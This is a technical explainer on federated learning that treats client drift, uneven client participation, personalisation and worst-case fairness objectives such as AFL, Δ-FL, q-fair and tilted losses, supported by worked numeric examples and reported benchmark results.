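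In the two-client example, if both clients solve the penalised problem completely, the shared model settles at 6.4 with μ = 1, at 8.3 with μ = 9 and at 8.9 with μ = 100. It never quite reaches the optimum of 9, and Pathak and Wainwright proved that FedProx, too, generally misses the optimum. A strong penalty also slows convergence. With μ = 100 the model needs about 15 rounds to halve its distance from the value where it settles, while with μ = 1 it covers 70% of that distance in one round.

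The evidence for FedProx is mixed. Li, Sahu and colleagues report an average gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous settings, though some of that may come from keeping the slow devices' work. Karimireddy and colleagues found it slower than FedAvg throughout their EMNIST comparison, but they fixed μ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning might help. In *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions*, Lee, Gong and colleagues tried several values on medical images split among 100 simulated clients. The best FedProx setting matched FedAvg at 98.25% on blood cells and reached 77.96% on skin lesions, against 77.86% for FedAvg. The strongest penalty they tried lowered the skin result to 69.98%. Their clients differed only in label proportions, and fairly mildly, so there was little drift for FedProx to correct.

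SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Each client stores c_i, an estimate of the slope of its own loss, and the server stores c, the average of these estimates.

1. The server sends out the model and c.
2. In each local step, the client computes its slope, subtracts c_i and adds c, then moves according to the result.
3. The client replaces c_i with the average slope it met during this round's training.
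4. The client returns the change in the model and the change in c_i, and the server averages both.

At w = 9, client 1's slope is 9 and client 2's is −9, so c₁ = 9, c₂ = −9 and c = 0. Client 1's corrected slope is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, and client 2's is −9 + 9 + 0 = 0. Neither client moves, however many local steps it takes, so the shared model can stay at the true optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's corrected slope zero at the shared optimum.

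SCAFFOLD doubles what clients upload because its corrections are as large as the model. Clients also have to store c_i between rounds. This is easy for a hospital that takes part in every round, but it doesn't help a phone that probably trains only once, because a phone in its first round has no estimate of its own gradient to subtract.

FedBN makes the clients' loss curves more alike. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. In FedBN, Li and colleagues keep all four on each client, while the server averages the rest of the network as usual.

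Suppose brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 at one hospital, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40 at another. Tumours lie two standard deviations above the mean at both, at 140 and 230. If each hospital normalizes with its own statistics, a tumour has a value of 2 at either site. If the server averaged the means and the variances, the shared mean would be 125 and the shared standard deviation about 32. A tumour at the first hospital would then have a value of about 0.5, lower than the 0.8 for ordinary healthy tissue at the second.

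Li and colleagues tested FedBN on five clients that each held digits from a different source. The most unusual client held photographs of house numbers. FedAvg gave it 62.9% accuracy, less than the 65.3% it got by training alone, and FedBN gave it 71.0%. They also tested FedBN on distinguishing people with autism from people without, using brain scans from four American research sites. FedBN beat FedAvg by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points at three sites and did worse by 2.1 points at the fourth. Those differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the sites had only 52 to 167 people each. The brain-scan result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence for FedBN.

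Local normalisation can also discard useful information. Suppose the two clients' losses come from an input of 1 and an outcome of 0 at client 1, and an input of 3 and an outcome of 30 at client 2. Dividing each input by its client's typical size makes the curves equally steep and removes the drift. But both clients now have an input of 1, with outcomes of 0 and 30, so no shared w can fit both. FedBN can fit both only because each client also keeps its own learned scale, so each client in effect has a slightly different model.

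### The harm that remains at the optimum

Correcting drift perfectly would put the two clients at w = 9, where client 1 has a loss of 40.5 and client 2 a loss of 4.5. The minimum of the average depends on how fast each client's loss changes, not on how evenly the loss is divided. Moving from 9 to 8.9 would lower client 1's loss by about 0.90 but raise client 2's by about 0.95, so the average would rise slightly and the optimiser would stay at 9. At w = 7.5 both clients would have a loss of 28.1, but a method that minimises the average wouldn't choose that point, because the average would rise from 22.5 to 28.1.

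FedProx and SCAFFOLD change how clients reach a shared model but not the objective. Pillutla and colleagues distinguish such methods from their own, which does change the objective. They warn that minimising the average can sacrifice performance on "difficult" clients. That would hold even for a training algorithm with no client drift.

Drift sometimes helps the worst-off client. With four local steps, the two-client model settles at w = 7.44, where the losses are 27.7 and 29.5. At the true optimum, w = 9, client 1's loss is 40.5, and SCAFFOLD would move the model back there. But the effect of drift depends on the weights. If client 1 had 90% of the weight and client 2 had 10%, the optimum would be w = 5 and client 2 would be worst off, with a loss of 112.5. Complete local training would then move the model to w = 1 and raise client 2's loss to 364.5. Drift favours clients with shallow loss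 curves, whether or not they have the highest loss, so it is unreliable as a way to achieve fairness.

### Clients that are seldom online

The server can average only the updates that reach it. When Google trained search suggestions for its keyboard, phones could take part only if they had at least 2 GB of memory and were charging, idle and on an unmetered network, so most trained overnight (*Applied Federated Learning*, 2018). *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's production system, reports the same night-time pattern and adds that 6% to 10% of devices dropped out on average. *FLINT* (2023) reports that a strict set of conditions at LinkedIn left 22% of clients available. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a published trace of real phones in which most devices were available less than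 40% of the time.

These conditions also affect whose data is used. Someone whose cheap phone has too little memory to train the model can still use the finished version. Because phones train overnight, the data in each round also depends on where it is night. The training population can differ greatly from the intended one. In the search-suggestion project, the developers wanted American and Canadian English, but many of the phones that trained were in India and other countries where phones often come set to American English.

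FedAvg turns differences in availability into weights. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, proved that if the server simply averages whatever arrives, it minimises an objective in which each client counts in proportion to how often it takes part. Their illustration has five clients, three of which take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. The frequent clients then count for about 30% each and the rare ones for about 5% each, where equal treatment would give everyone 20%. (Their remedy, FedeRage, gives more weight to high losses.)

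In the two-client example, suppose that one client trains in each round, taking one small step, and that client 1 is available for only a tenth of the rounds. The objective becomes 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₂, and the model settles around w = 9.88. Client 1's loss rises from 40.5 to 48.8, although its data and its intended weight haven't changed. Each client takes only one step, so there is no drift to correct.

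A server that knew each client's availability could give rare clients larger weights when they appear, but it usually doesn't know, and phones don't identify themselves. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) analyses a simpler rule, which makes every client wait a minimum number of rounds before it trains again. As the wait grows, frequent clients are excluded for longer and participation becomes more even, until at the longest possible wait all clients take turns equally. The server doesn't need to know the availabilities, but fewer clients are ready in each round, so training may have to slow down.

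No waiting rule can include people who never enrol. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) separates enrolment from participation and multiplies their probabilities. If 50% of the owners of new phones enrol and 40% of those train on a given night, 20% contribute. If 10% of the owners of old phones enrol and 20% of those train, 2% contribute. Reweighting can correct for that tenfold gap, though it makes training noisier, but it can't correct for a group that is absent. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no set of weights can make representative of women.

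Hospitals are nearly always online once they have joined, so bias in their data comes mainly from which hospitals and patients are enrolled. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The patients scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia, so a model trained on their scans might mistake the signs of another disease for cancer in a more typical patient.

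### When no single model can serve everyone

If the same input needs different answers at two clients, a model that receives only that input must be wrong for at least one of them. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) gives the example of one person's handwritten 1 that looks like another person's 7. In the contrast-dose example, a brightness of 10 meant a volume of 8 at one hospital and 5 at the other. The best compromise, 6.5, is wrong by 1.5 at both. Worst-group training can keep the error at both hospitals from exceeding 1.5, but it can't produce the right answer for either.

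Sometimes the remedy is to add a missing input. If the hospitals recorded the dose and gave it to the model, volume would equal brightness minus dose everywhere, and one model would work for all of them. If nobody can record the cause of the difference, each client needs its own version of all or part of the model, which is called personalisation. Kairouz and colleagues observe that this can make an extreme case trivial. If each phone only ever produces one label, a shared model may struggle, but a separate model on each phone can predict that label every time.

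The simplest form of personalization is fine-tuning, in which a client continues training the finished shared model on its own data. In the two-client example, client 1 starts at w = 9, takes five steps of size 0.1 and reaches 5.3, which cuts its loss from 40.5 to 14.1. With enough steps, the loss approaches zero. But when a client has few records, its optimum depends partly on which records it happens to have, and long fine-tuning will overfit to them. Other methods therefore keep each local model close to the shared one, or keep only some layers local, as FedBN does.

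Clustering is a compromise between training one shared model and training one model per client. The server groups similar clients and trains a model for each group. The rationale in *A Robust Clustered Federated Learning Approach for Non-IID Data with Quantity Skew* (2025) is that some clients' datasets show similar patterns. Each model gets more data than a single client has, but the server may put a client in the wrong group. Kairouz and colleagues describe a variant for phones that needs only one training run and averages different stages of it to make models for different time zones.

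Personalisation helped in the iron-deficiency project. Zhang and colleagues compared methods by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random deficient person above a random person who isn't deficient. Training on local data alone gave 0.947 at the Amsterdam hospital and 0.856 for the blood donors. FedAvg lowered both, to 0.938 and 0.843, and FedProx recovered part of the loss. FedMAP, their personalised method, keeps each local model close to a learned common pattern and bases each client's weight on more than its record count. It reached 0.959 and 0.867.

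Zhang and colleagues attribute FedAvg's result to weighting by size, since Amsterdam had about 1.4 times as many training records. That would explain why FedAvg did poorly on the donors' data, but not why Amsterdam did worse than it had when training alone. Drift is a likelier cause, since each round made ten passes over the local data, and a real conflict between the two sites' labels is also likelier. The gains from FedMAP are about 0.01 at two sites, with no significance tests between the methods.

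Most personalisation methods help a new client only if it has labelled data, meaning inputs with their correct outcomes. This matters for any model that will spread beyond its first users. Fine-tuning needs labels, and so do clustering methods that choose a group by comparing the losses or updates of different clients. Phones often get labels automatically, because the next word that someone types is the label for the words before it, so a new phone will have some within days. A hospital may have to wait months to learn which patients had the disease, or pay specialists to label scans. It also needs enough cases to check its personal version, and with 500 records and a disease rate of 2.8%, it would have only 14.

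A new client without labelled data can still adapt the shared model by calculating its own normalisation statistics, which require only inputs. Li and colleagues tried this with FedBN on two new clients whose digits they had thickened, thinned or otherwise distorted. Each client computed its own means and standard deviations and used the average of the existing clients' learned scales and shifts. Accuracy was 92.5% and 94.6%, each about one percentage point above FedAvg. This method corrects for a new scanner but not for a new labelling rule. Apart from this adjustment, a hospital that joins without labelled records has to use the shared model unchanged, so the training objective matters most to clients that took no part in training.

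## Training for the worst mixture of clients instead of the average

If a hospital has to use the shared model unchanged, how well the model works for its patients depends on how much weight similar patients had in training. FedAvg weights each group of patients by its share of the records used in training. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) questions whether that mixture should be the target. In its example, most of the phones in training are expensive, and 70% of their owners are engineers or other technical users. A few cheaper phones also take part, and 95% of their owners are not technical. If most phones in use are cheaper, FedAvg trains the model for the wrong population, and adding more data in the same proportions won't correct this.

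### The agnostic objective

Mohri and colleagues call their method agnostic federated learning, or AFL, because it assumes no particular mixture. For any given model, some mixture of clients produces the highest loss. AFL chooses the model for which that highest loss is as low as possible:

minimise over w the maximum over λ in Λ of λ_1 f_1(w) + λ_2 f_2(w) + … + λ_K f_K(w)

Λ is the ambiguity set, the mixtures that the developers want to guard against. If it contains only the mixture given by the record counts, there is nothing to maximise over, so the objective is the same as FedAvg's. The largest Λ contains every possible mixture.

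When every mixture is allowed, the maximum is simply the loss of the worst client. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it, and it reaches that number when all the weight is there. At FedAvg's prediction of 2.45 days, the three hospitals had losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 15.40. The mixture (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a loss of 7.77, the mixture (0, 0, 1) has a loss of 15.40, and no mixture has more. Guarding against infinitely many populations therefore comes down to lowering the highest of K numbers. The equivalence is also useful in reverse. If no hospital has an expected loss above 4.5, then no population that mixes their patients has one either, whatever the proportions. (Patients unlike any at these hospitals are another matter.)

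For the three hospitals, AFL gives w = 5, halfway between the average stays of 2 days at Hospital A and 8 days at Hospital C. C's loss falls from 15.4 to 4.5, but A's rises from 0.10 to 4.5, and B's loss is 2. The model now overpredicts the average stay by three days at Hospital A, which has 80% of the patients. The average loss over all records rises from 0.87 to 4.1.

Choosing between 2.45 and 5 is partly an ethical decision. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes FedAvg's objective as utilitarian, because it maximises an average of the clients' utilities, and AFL's as egalitarian, because it prioritises the worst-off client.

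### The hardest mixture

The two-client example had losses f₁(w) = ½w² and f₂(w) = 4.5(w − 10)². Between 0 and 10, raising w increases client 1's loss and reduces client 2's, so the higher of the two is lowest where they meet:

½w² = 4.5(10 − w)², so w = 3(10 − w), so w = 7.5

Both clients then have a loss of 28.1. Compared with w = 9, where the average loss is lowest, client 1's loss is 12.4 lower and client 2's is 23.6 higher. The two losses are equal because changing w to lower one client's loss raises the other's. If one client had the highest loss at every value of w, AFL would fit the model to that client alone.

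Mohri and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which one player picks w to lower the loss and the other picks λ to raise it. If the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the game has an equilibrium. In this example, the equilibrium is w = 7.5 with λ = (0.75, 0.25). Client 1's slope there is 7.5 and client 2's is −22.5, so the weighted sum 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 22.5 is zero, and further training on this mixture would leave w unchanged.

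The equilibrium mixture is the hardest. Its best model has an average loss of 28.1, compared with 22.5 for the best model under either equal weights or weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the convex case, AFL therefore amounts to ordinary weighted training on the hardest mixture. Nobody knows that mixture's weights in advance, so the server has to find them while the model trains.

### A gap that more data cannot close

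Mohri and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, training on the average objective can lead to a higher worst-case loss than AFL. Their proof uses two clients and a single input, such as two clinics that see the same pattern of symptoms. Every patient with the pattern has the disease at clinic 1, and half do at clinic 2. The clinics have the same number of patients. The model sees only the pattern, so it gives every patient the same probability p of having the disease.

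The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Clinic 1's loss is −ln p, and clinic 2's is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

1. Across both clinics, three quarters of the patients have the disease, so the average loss is lowest at p = ¾. Clinic 1's loss is then ln(4/3), or 0.29, and clinic 2's is ln(4/√3), or 0.84.
2. At p = ½, both clinics have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A higher p would raise clinic 2's loss and a lower p would raise clinic 1's, so this is the AFL solution.
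3. The worst-case losses differ by ln(4/√3) − ln 2 = ln(2/√3), which is about 0.14.

The calculation uses the true proportions at each clinic, so it has no sampling error that more records could reduce. The proposition is correct, but it is weaker support for AFL than it appears. Lowering clinic 2's loss by 0.14 raised clinic 1's by 0.41, and the remaining loss at clinic 2 comes from a coin toss that no model could predict.

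### How much data the worst mixture rests on

With real records, the server measures each client's loss on a sample, and AFL may put nearly all the weight on the smallest sample. Mohri and colleagues quantified the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every model and every mixture λ in Λ at once:

true loss ≤ measured loss + 2R(λ) + Mε + M √( s(λ)/(2n) × ln(N/δ) )

R(λ) measures how easily this kind of model can fit random noise when the records have these weights. M is the largest possible loss, n is the total number of records, and N is the number of mixtures needed to approximate everything in Λ to within ε. The important new term is s(λ), called the skewness:

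s(λ) = n × (λ_1²/n_1 + λ_2²/n_2 + … + λ_K²/n_K)

The skewness s(λ) is 1 when the weights are proportional to the sites' record counts, and it grows as they diverge. Dividing the total number of records n by s(λ) gives an effective sample size.

| Weight on the small site | Skewness | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (its share of the records) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 25 | 396 |
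| 100% | 100 | 100 |

A guarantee for every mixture has to cover the last row, so it is based on 100 records even though the network has 10,000. The last term of the bound is then ten times as large as in the first row. For a loss between 0 and 1, two sites and δ = 0.05, it is 0.14 instead of 0.014. Actual errors may be much smaller than this upper bound, but Mohri and colleagues state that the skewness also appears in a lower bound, so the problem isn't just a loose proof. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* also warns that AFL can generalise badly when the wrong client happens to be the worst one.

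They suggest limiting the damage by leaving implausible mixtures out of Λ or grouping many small clients into a few larger ones. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the objective when λ moves far from the record proportions.

Their first experiment included a group of this kind. They trained a simple model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and split the people into 413 with doctorates and 32,148 without. Compared with ordinary training, AFL raised accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5% for the doctorate holders and lowered it from 82.2% to 80.2% for the others. A model trained only on the doctorate holders reached 73.6% for them but 53.1% for the others.

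Another experiment imitated a phone keyboard by training one language model on film dialogue and written documents. AFL cut perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better, from 97.0 to 86.3 on documents but raised it from 62.5 to 78.5 on dialogue. Losses moved in the intended direction in both experiments, but each had only two groups, so they are weak evidence of how AFL would perform across thousands of phones.

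### Noise that no model can remove

The length-of-stay example left out the variation in stays within each hospital, which affects AFL because it compares the hospitals' whole losses. Suppose stays vary around each hospital's average with a standard deviation of 1 day at A and B and 6 days at C. With half the squared error as the loss, this variation adds 0.5 to A's loss and 18 to C's, whatever the model predicts. At w = 5, A's loss is 5.0 and C's is 22.5, so AFL keeps moving w towards C's average and stops at w = 7.92, where both losses are 18.0. The prediction is then nearly six days too long for A's patients on average, and C's loss is almost entirely variation that the model can't reduce.

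*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes subtracting the unavoidable part of each client's loss. Let f_i* be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type could reach on client i. The excess loss, or regret, is f_i(w) − f_i*, and the method minimises the highest excess loss instead of the highest loss. For the three hospitals, this again subtracts 0.5 and 18, and the model returns to w = 5. The two clinics have unavoidable losses of 0 and 0.69, and the solution is p = 0.8, with an excess loss of 0.22 at each. Ordinary averaging gave p = 0.75 and AFL gave p = 0.5, so averaging does better than AFL on this measure in the proposition's example.

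Their example also shows how AFL can choose the worse of two models. One distribution always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. One model predicts 0.3 for both distributions, the other predicts 0.6 for both, and the loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin toss | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
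| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

AFL picks 0.6 because its highest loss is slightly lower. But the true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better compromise.

Minimizing the highest excess loss can also select a poor model, as Agarwal and Zhang also describe. Suppose model X has losses of 0 and 1 on two distributions, model Y has 0.5 and 0.9, and model Z has 0.51 and 0.4. The lowest losses on the two distributions are 0 and 0.4, so the highest excess losses are 0.6 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.51 for Z. Minimizing the highest excess loss selects Y, although Z is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. AFL selects Z, which is arguably right. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best achievable losses reflect overfitting.

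Estimating f_i* is a real worry for small clients. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) estimates it by running a separate training process for each distribution, and a hospital could do the same with its own records. But a flexible model may memorise 500 records and reach a loss near zero on them, which would make the hospital's excess loss under any shared model look large. Millions of phones with a few hundred words each would produce worse estimates, and the server could hardly keep track of them all.

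The newest federated version, *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026), is for hospital-like networks. It assumes that each client has estimated its best local loss, and defines the client's loss gap as the amount by which its current loss exceeds that best. The paper's algorithm, EAGLE, minimizes the average loss plus the variance of the gaps. In each round, clients report their gaps and the server gives larger weights to clients with larger gaps. In tests on handwritten characters, EAGLE reduced the variance of the gaps, and its overall performance was comparable to or better than that of FedAvg and several methods that compare raw losses. Its goal differs from AFL's, because the gaps can be similar even when the largest one is not small.

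### Equality by making others worse

Clients' gaps or losses can be made similar by helping the worst-off client or by harming the others. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call harming the others levelling down. They object most strongly when the harm to one group isn't what produces the benefit to another. For example, making a cancer-screening model miss more tumours in one group only to match another group's rate helps nobody. They argue that this needlessly harms people, shows a lack of equal concern for those affected, and falls short of the aims of equality law and of many theories of distributive justice.

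In the two-client example, the losses are equal at w = 7.5, but they are also equal at w = 15, where both are 112.5. A criterion based only on the differences or only on the ratios between clients' losses can't tell these two models apart. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses a fairness index based on the ratio of large losses to small ones. The paper reports that its method reduced disparities while the models kept their performance, but a ratio alone wouldn't guarantee that performance is maintained.

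AFL would never choose w = 15, because lowering both losses lowers the maximum. An objective that gives every client's loss a nonnegative weight never gets worse when one client's loss falls and the others stay the same. Variance penalties lack this property. EAGLE's weight for a client is 1 plus a constant times the sum of the differences between its gap and each other client's gap. With a strong enough penalty, the weight of a client with a small gap becomes negative, and that client's training then raises its own loss. Erraji and colleagues observed something similar in practice. Beyond a certain strength, the penalty no longer helped the clients with the largest gaps and only reduced overall performance, which they too call levelling down.

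Mohri and colleagues say that AFL doesn't degrade other groups unless this affects the worst-off one, but its objective doesn't guarantee this. Losses of 1.0 and 0.2 have the same maximum as losses of 1.0 and 0.9, so a developer who cares about the second client has to add a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the model with the lower average loss.

In the remaining trade, one client gains because another loses. At w = 7.5, client 2 gives up 23.6 so that client 1 can gain 12.4. This isn't the kind of levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to, but it still needs a justification. It is easier to defend when client 2's performance remains good enough for its purpose, which might not be the case if its loss corresponds to predicting a two-day stay as five days.

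Their alternative is to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group and improve the performance of any group that falls short. In the two-client example, capping each loss at 32 gives w = 8, with losses of 32 and 18. The average loss is 25, compared with 28.1 for AFL and 22.5 for ordinary training. This is probably the best approach for hospitals when clinicians can name a threshold, since ten hospitals need only ten constraints. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, point out that the same approach on phones would need hundreds to millions of constraints.

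### Objectives between the average and the worst client

AFL's remaining weakness is that a single client can dominate. That client may have unavoidably noisy data, very few records, or a labelling mistake that its staff haven't noticed. Several objectives reduce its influence by spreading the weight over more clients.

The superquantile is the average loss over the worst-off fraction θ of clients. In finance, where it is often called conditional value at risk (CVaR), it measures the average loss on an investment's worst days. Pillutla and colleagues minimize it with Δ-FL. The superquantile equals the ordinary average loss at θ = 1 and approaches the worst client's loss as θ shrinks to 0. Δ-FL is also equivalent to AFL with a cap on the mixture weights. Among n equal clients, no weight may exceed 1/(θn), so with five clients and θ = 0.4, no client can have more than half the weight.

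*Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022) measures how closely a new population resembles the training population by its conformity. Conformity is the smallest ratio of a client's training weight to its weight in the new mixture. The three hospitals had training weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A population with weights of 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10 has a conformity of 0.5, because Hospital C's weight has doubled. Under the cap, training with θ = 0.5 covers every mixture with a conformity of 0.5 or more.

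The starting weights matter as much as θ. With θ = 0.5 and starting weights based on record counts, Hospital C can have at most 10% of the weight, and the model settles at w = 2.6, barely above FedAvg's 2.45. With the same θ and equal starting weights for the three hospitals, it settles at w = 5, the same value as AFL.

The q-fair objective of Li, Sanjabi and colleagues comes from methods for sharing capacity among users of wireless networks. It raises each client's loss to the power q + 1 before averaging, which in effect multiplies each client's training weight by its loss to the power q. With q = 0 the objective is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the worst client's loss.

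Tilted loss replaces the average of the client losses f_i with (1/ν) ln of the average of e^(ν f_i), so a client's weight grows exponentially with its loss. Pillutla and colleagues note that this is the same measure economists call entropic risk.

The penalty that Mohri and colleagues derived from their bound allows every mixture but lowers the objective more for mixtures further from the record proportions. It subtracts μ times the sum of (λ_i − n_i/n)²/(n_i/n), and that sum equals the skewness minus 1. If the clients have equal amounts of data and no weight reaches zero, the maximum over mixtures is the average loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 4μ. The variance term resembles EAGLE's, but here the weights can't go below zero. Developers who think some mixtures are more likely than others can also add the logarithm of each mixture's probability to the objective.

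The table shows each of these objectives for five equal clients with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The last column converts each objective to the scale of the losses. For q = 1, this means taking the square root of the average squared loss.

| Objective | Weights on the five clients | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 |
| q-fair, q = 1 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.24, 0.40 | 0.57 |
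| Tilted, ν = 2 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on λ, μ = 0.2 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Superquantile, θ = 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Worst client | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

The q-fair, tilted and penalised objectives give similar weights here but respond differently when the losses change. Suppose a labelling error raises the last client's loss from 1.0 to 10. Its weight rises to 0.87 under the q-fair objective and to almost 1 under the tilted and penalised ones, but stays at 0.50 under the superquantile. If every client's loss rises by 1 instead, perhaps because the task is noisier everywhere, the q-fair weight on the last client falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the other objectives' weights don't change.

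The q-fair parameter is therefore hard to choose in advance. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues settled on values ranging from 0.001 to 5 across four datasets. The superquantile's θ has a plainer meaning, which makes it easier for a hospital committee to discuss, but at any given moment the objective ignores clients outside the worst-off fraction. None of these objectives solves the problem of unavoidable noise, although each could use excess losses instead of raw ones.

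### Results on handwriting and tweets

A softer objective can still raise the average error. Laguel and colleagues show this with a small regression problem in which 80% of the points follow one curve and 20% follow a different one. They trained on the worst tenth of the points, with each point standing in for a client. The 95th percentile of the errors fell from 24.0 to 17.8, but the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.6. Even the 80th percentile rose, from 9.7 to 13.9.

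Results on federated benchmarks have been more favorable. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues compared the q-fair objective with the ordinary one on four datasets and looked at the 10% of devices with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst 10%, ordinary | Worst 10%, q-fair | Average, ordinary | Average, q-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 18.8% | 31.1% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Vehicle sensors | 43.0% | 69.9% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
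| Tweets (Sent140) | 15.9% | 23.0% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Shakespeare | 39.7% | 42.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% |

They also ran AFL on the census data, where it reached 73.0% accuracy for doctorate holders and the q-fair objective reached 74.4%. The q-fair objective did slightly better on the group that AFL is supposed to protect, though AFL's result varied by 2.2 points between runs. An exact worst-case solution couldn't have a higher worst-group training loss than the q-fair solution, so the likely reasons are that AFL is harder to train, that it generalises less well, or that accuracy and loss don't move together. AFL also needed more rounds, and they suspect that the sharp corners in its objective, which occur where the worst client changes, slow it down.

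Pillutla and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two datasets. The EMNIST clients here are 1,730 writers of handwritten characters. In Sent140, the clients are 877 Twitter users, and the model classifies tweets as positive or negative. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each dataset, without differential privacy. The neural network was a convolutional network (ConvNet) for the characters and a recurrent network (RNN) for the tweets.

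Each cell below gives the 90th percentile of the error rate across test clients and then the mean error, both as percentages averaged over five runs. For the worst-client row, Pillutla and colleagues approximated AFL with the q-fair objective at q = 10, because they found that it trained more stably than AFL's own algorithm and performed similarly. On the five example losses, q = 10 puts 99% of the weight on the worst client.

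| Method | EMNIST, linear | EMNIST, ConvNet | Sent140, linear | Sent140, RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.7 / 34.4 | 28.5 / 16.6 | 46.8 / 34.8 | 49.7 / 30.2 |
| q-fair, best q | 49.9 / 34.3 | 28.0 / 16.6 | 46.4 / 34.5 | 48.7 / 30.0 |
| Tilted, best ν | 48.6 / 34.0 | 25.5 / 15.7 | 46.7 / 34.7 | 46.5 / 30.0 |
| Worst client (q = 10) | 51.6 / 39.3 | 45.1 / 33.0 | 47.5 / 36.0 | 57.8 / 37.7 |
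| Δ-FL, θ = 0.8 | 49.1 / 34.5 | 26.2 / 16.1 | 46.4 / 34.4 | 46.5 / 30.3 |
| Δ-FL, θ = 0.5 | 48.4 / 35.0 | 23.7 / 15.5 | 46.6 / 35.3 | 50.5 / 33.6 |
| Δ-FL, θ = 0.1 | 50.3 / 38.3 | 25.5 / 16.4 | 51.4 / 37.8 | 86.5 / 52.0 |

The ConvNet results are the clearest. Training for the worst client gave a 90th-percentile error of 45.1%, compared with 28.5% for FedAvg, and doubled the mean error. Δ-FL with θ = 0.5 had a 90th-percentile error of 23.7% and a slightly lower mean error than FedAvg. Pillutla and colleagues take the lower mean as a sign that the test clients differ on average from the training clients.

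In the other three columns, the best robust method beats FedAvg by 0.4 to 3.2 points at the 90th percentile. The largest gain is on the Sent140 RNN, where results varied by about four points between runs, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence for Δ-FL in this benchmark therefore comes from one of the four models.

The poor results for the worst client are also weaker evidence against AFL than they look. Pillutla and colleagues tuned the learning rate for FedAvg, then used the same schedule and number of rounds for every method. An objective that puts nearly all its weight on one client may need smaller steps and more rounds, so the 45.1% could partly reflect unfinished training. AFL doesn't minimise the 90th percentile, either. But a developer with a fixed budget for tuning and training would face the same difficulty.

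Δ-FL becomes unstable when θ is small. The Sent140 RNN was trained with 50 clients per round, so with θ = 0.1 only about five contributed to each update, and the 90th-percentile error reached 86.5%. A project that wants 100 contributing phones per round must recruit 200 at θ = 0.5 and 1,000 at θ = 0.1, which may be impossible when few phones are charging.

Pillutla and colleagues then let each test client fine-tune the ConvNet on some of its own labelled data. The 90th-percentile error fell to 8.7% for FedAvg, 8.7% for Δ-FL with θ = 0.8, and 8.8% for Δ-FL with θ = 0.5. The mean errors were also nearly the same, so the choice of objective made almost no difference on this task when clients could fine-tune. Δ-FL had its five-point advantage only for writers who had to use the shared model unchanged.

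## How the server finds the worst mixture round by round

We could solve for the hardest mixture in the two-client example, λ = (0.75, 0.25), because we had both loss formulas. A real server doesn't have these formulas, so it has to repeatedly send out a model, collect the losses that clients measure on it, and adjust λ slightly. Worst-group training therefore alternates between two steps. The clients train the model on the current mixture, which lowers the weighted loss, and the server then shifts weight towards the clients with the highest losses, which raises the weighted loss.

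### One update of the weights

Suppose three clients each have a weight of 1/3 and report losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. In an exponentiated update, the server multiplies each weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a step size, and then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to 1. With s = 1:

| Client | Loss | Old weight × e^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.497 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.27 |
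| 3 | 1.2 | 1.107 | 0.50 |

The weighted loss rises from 0.73 to 0.86, and client 3 counts for half of the next round of training.

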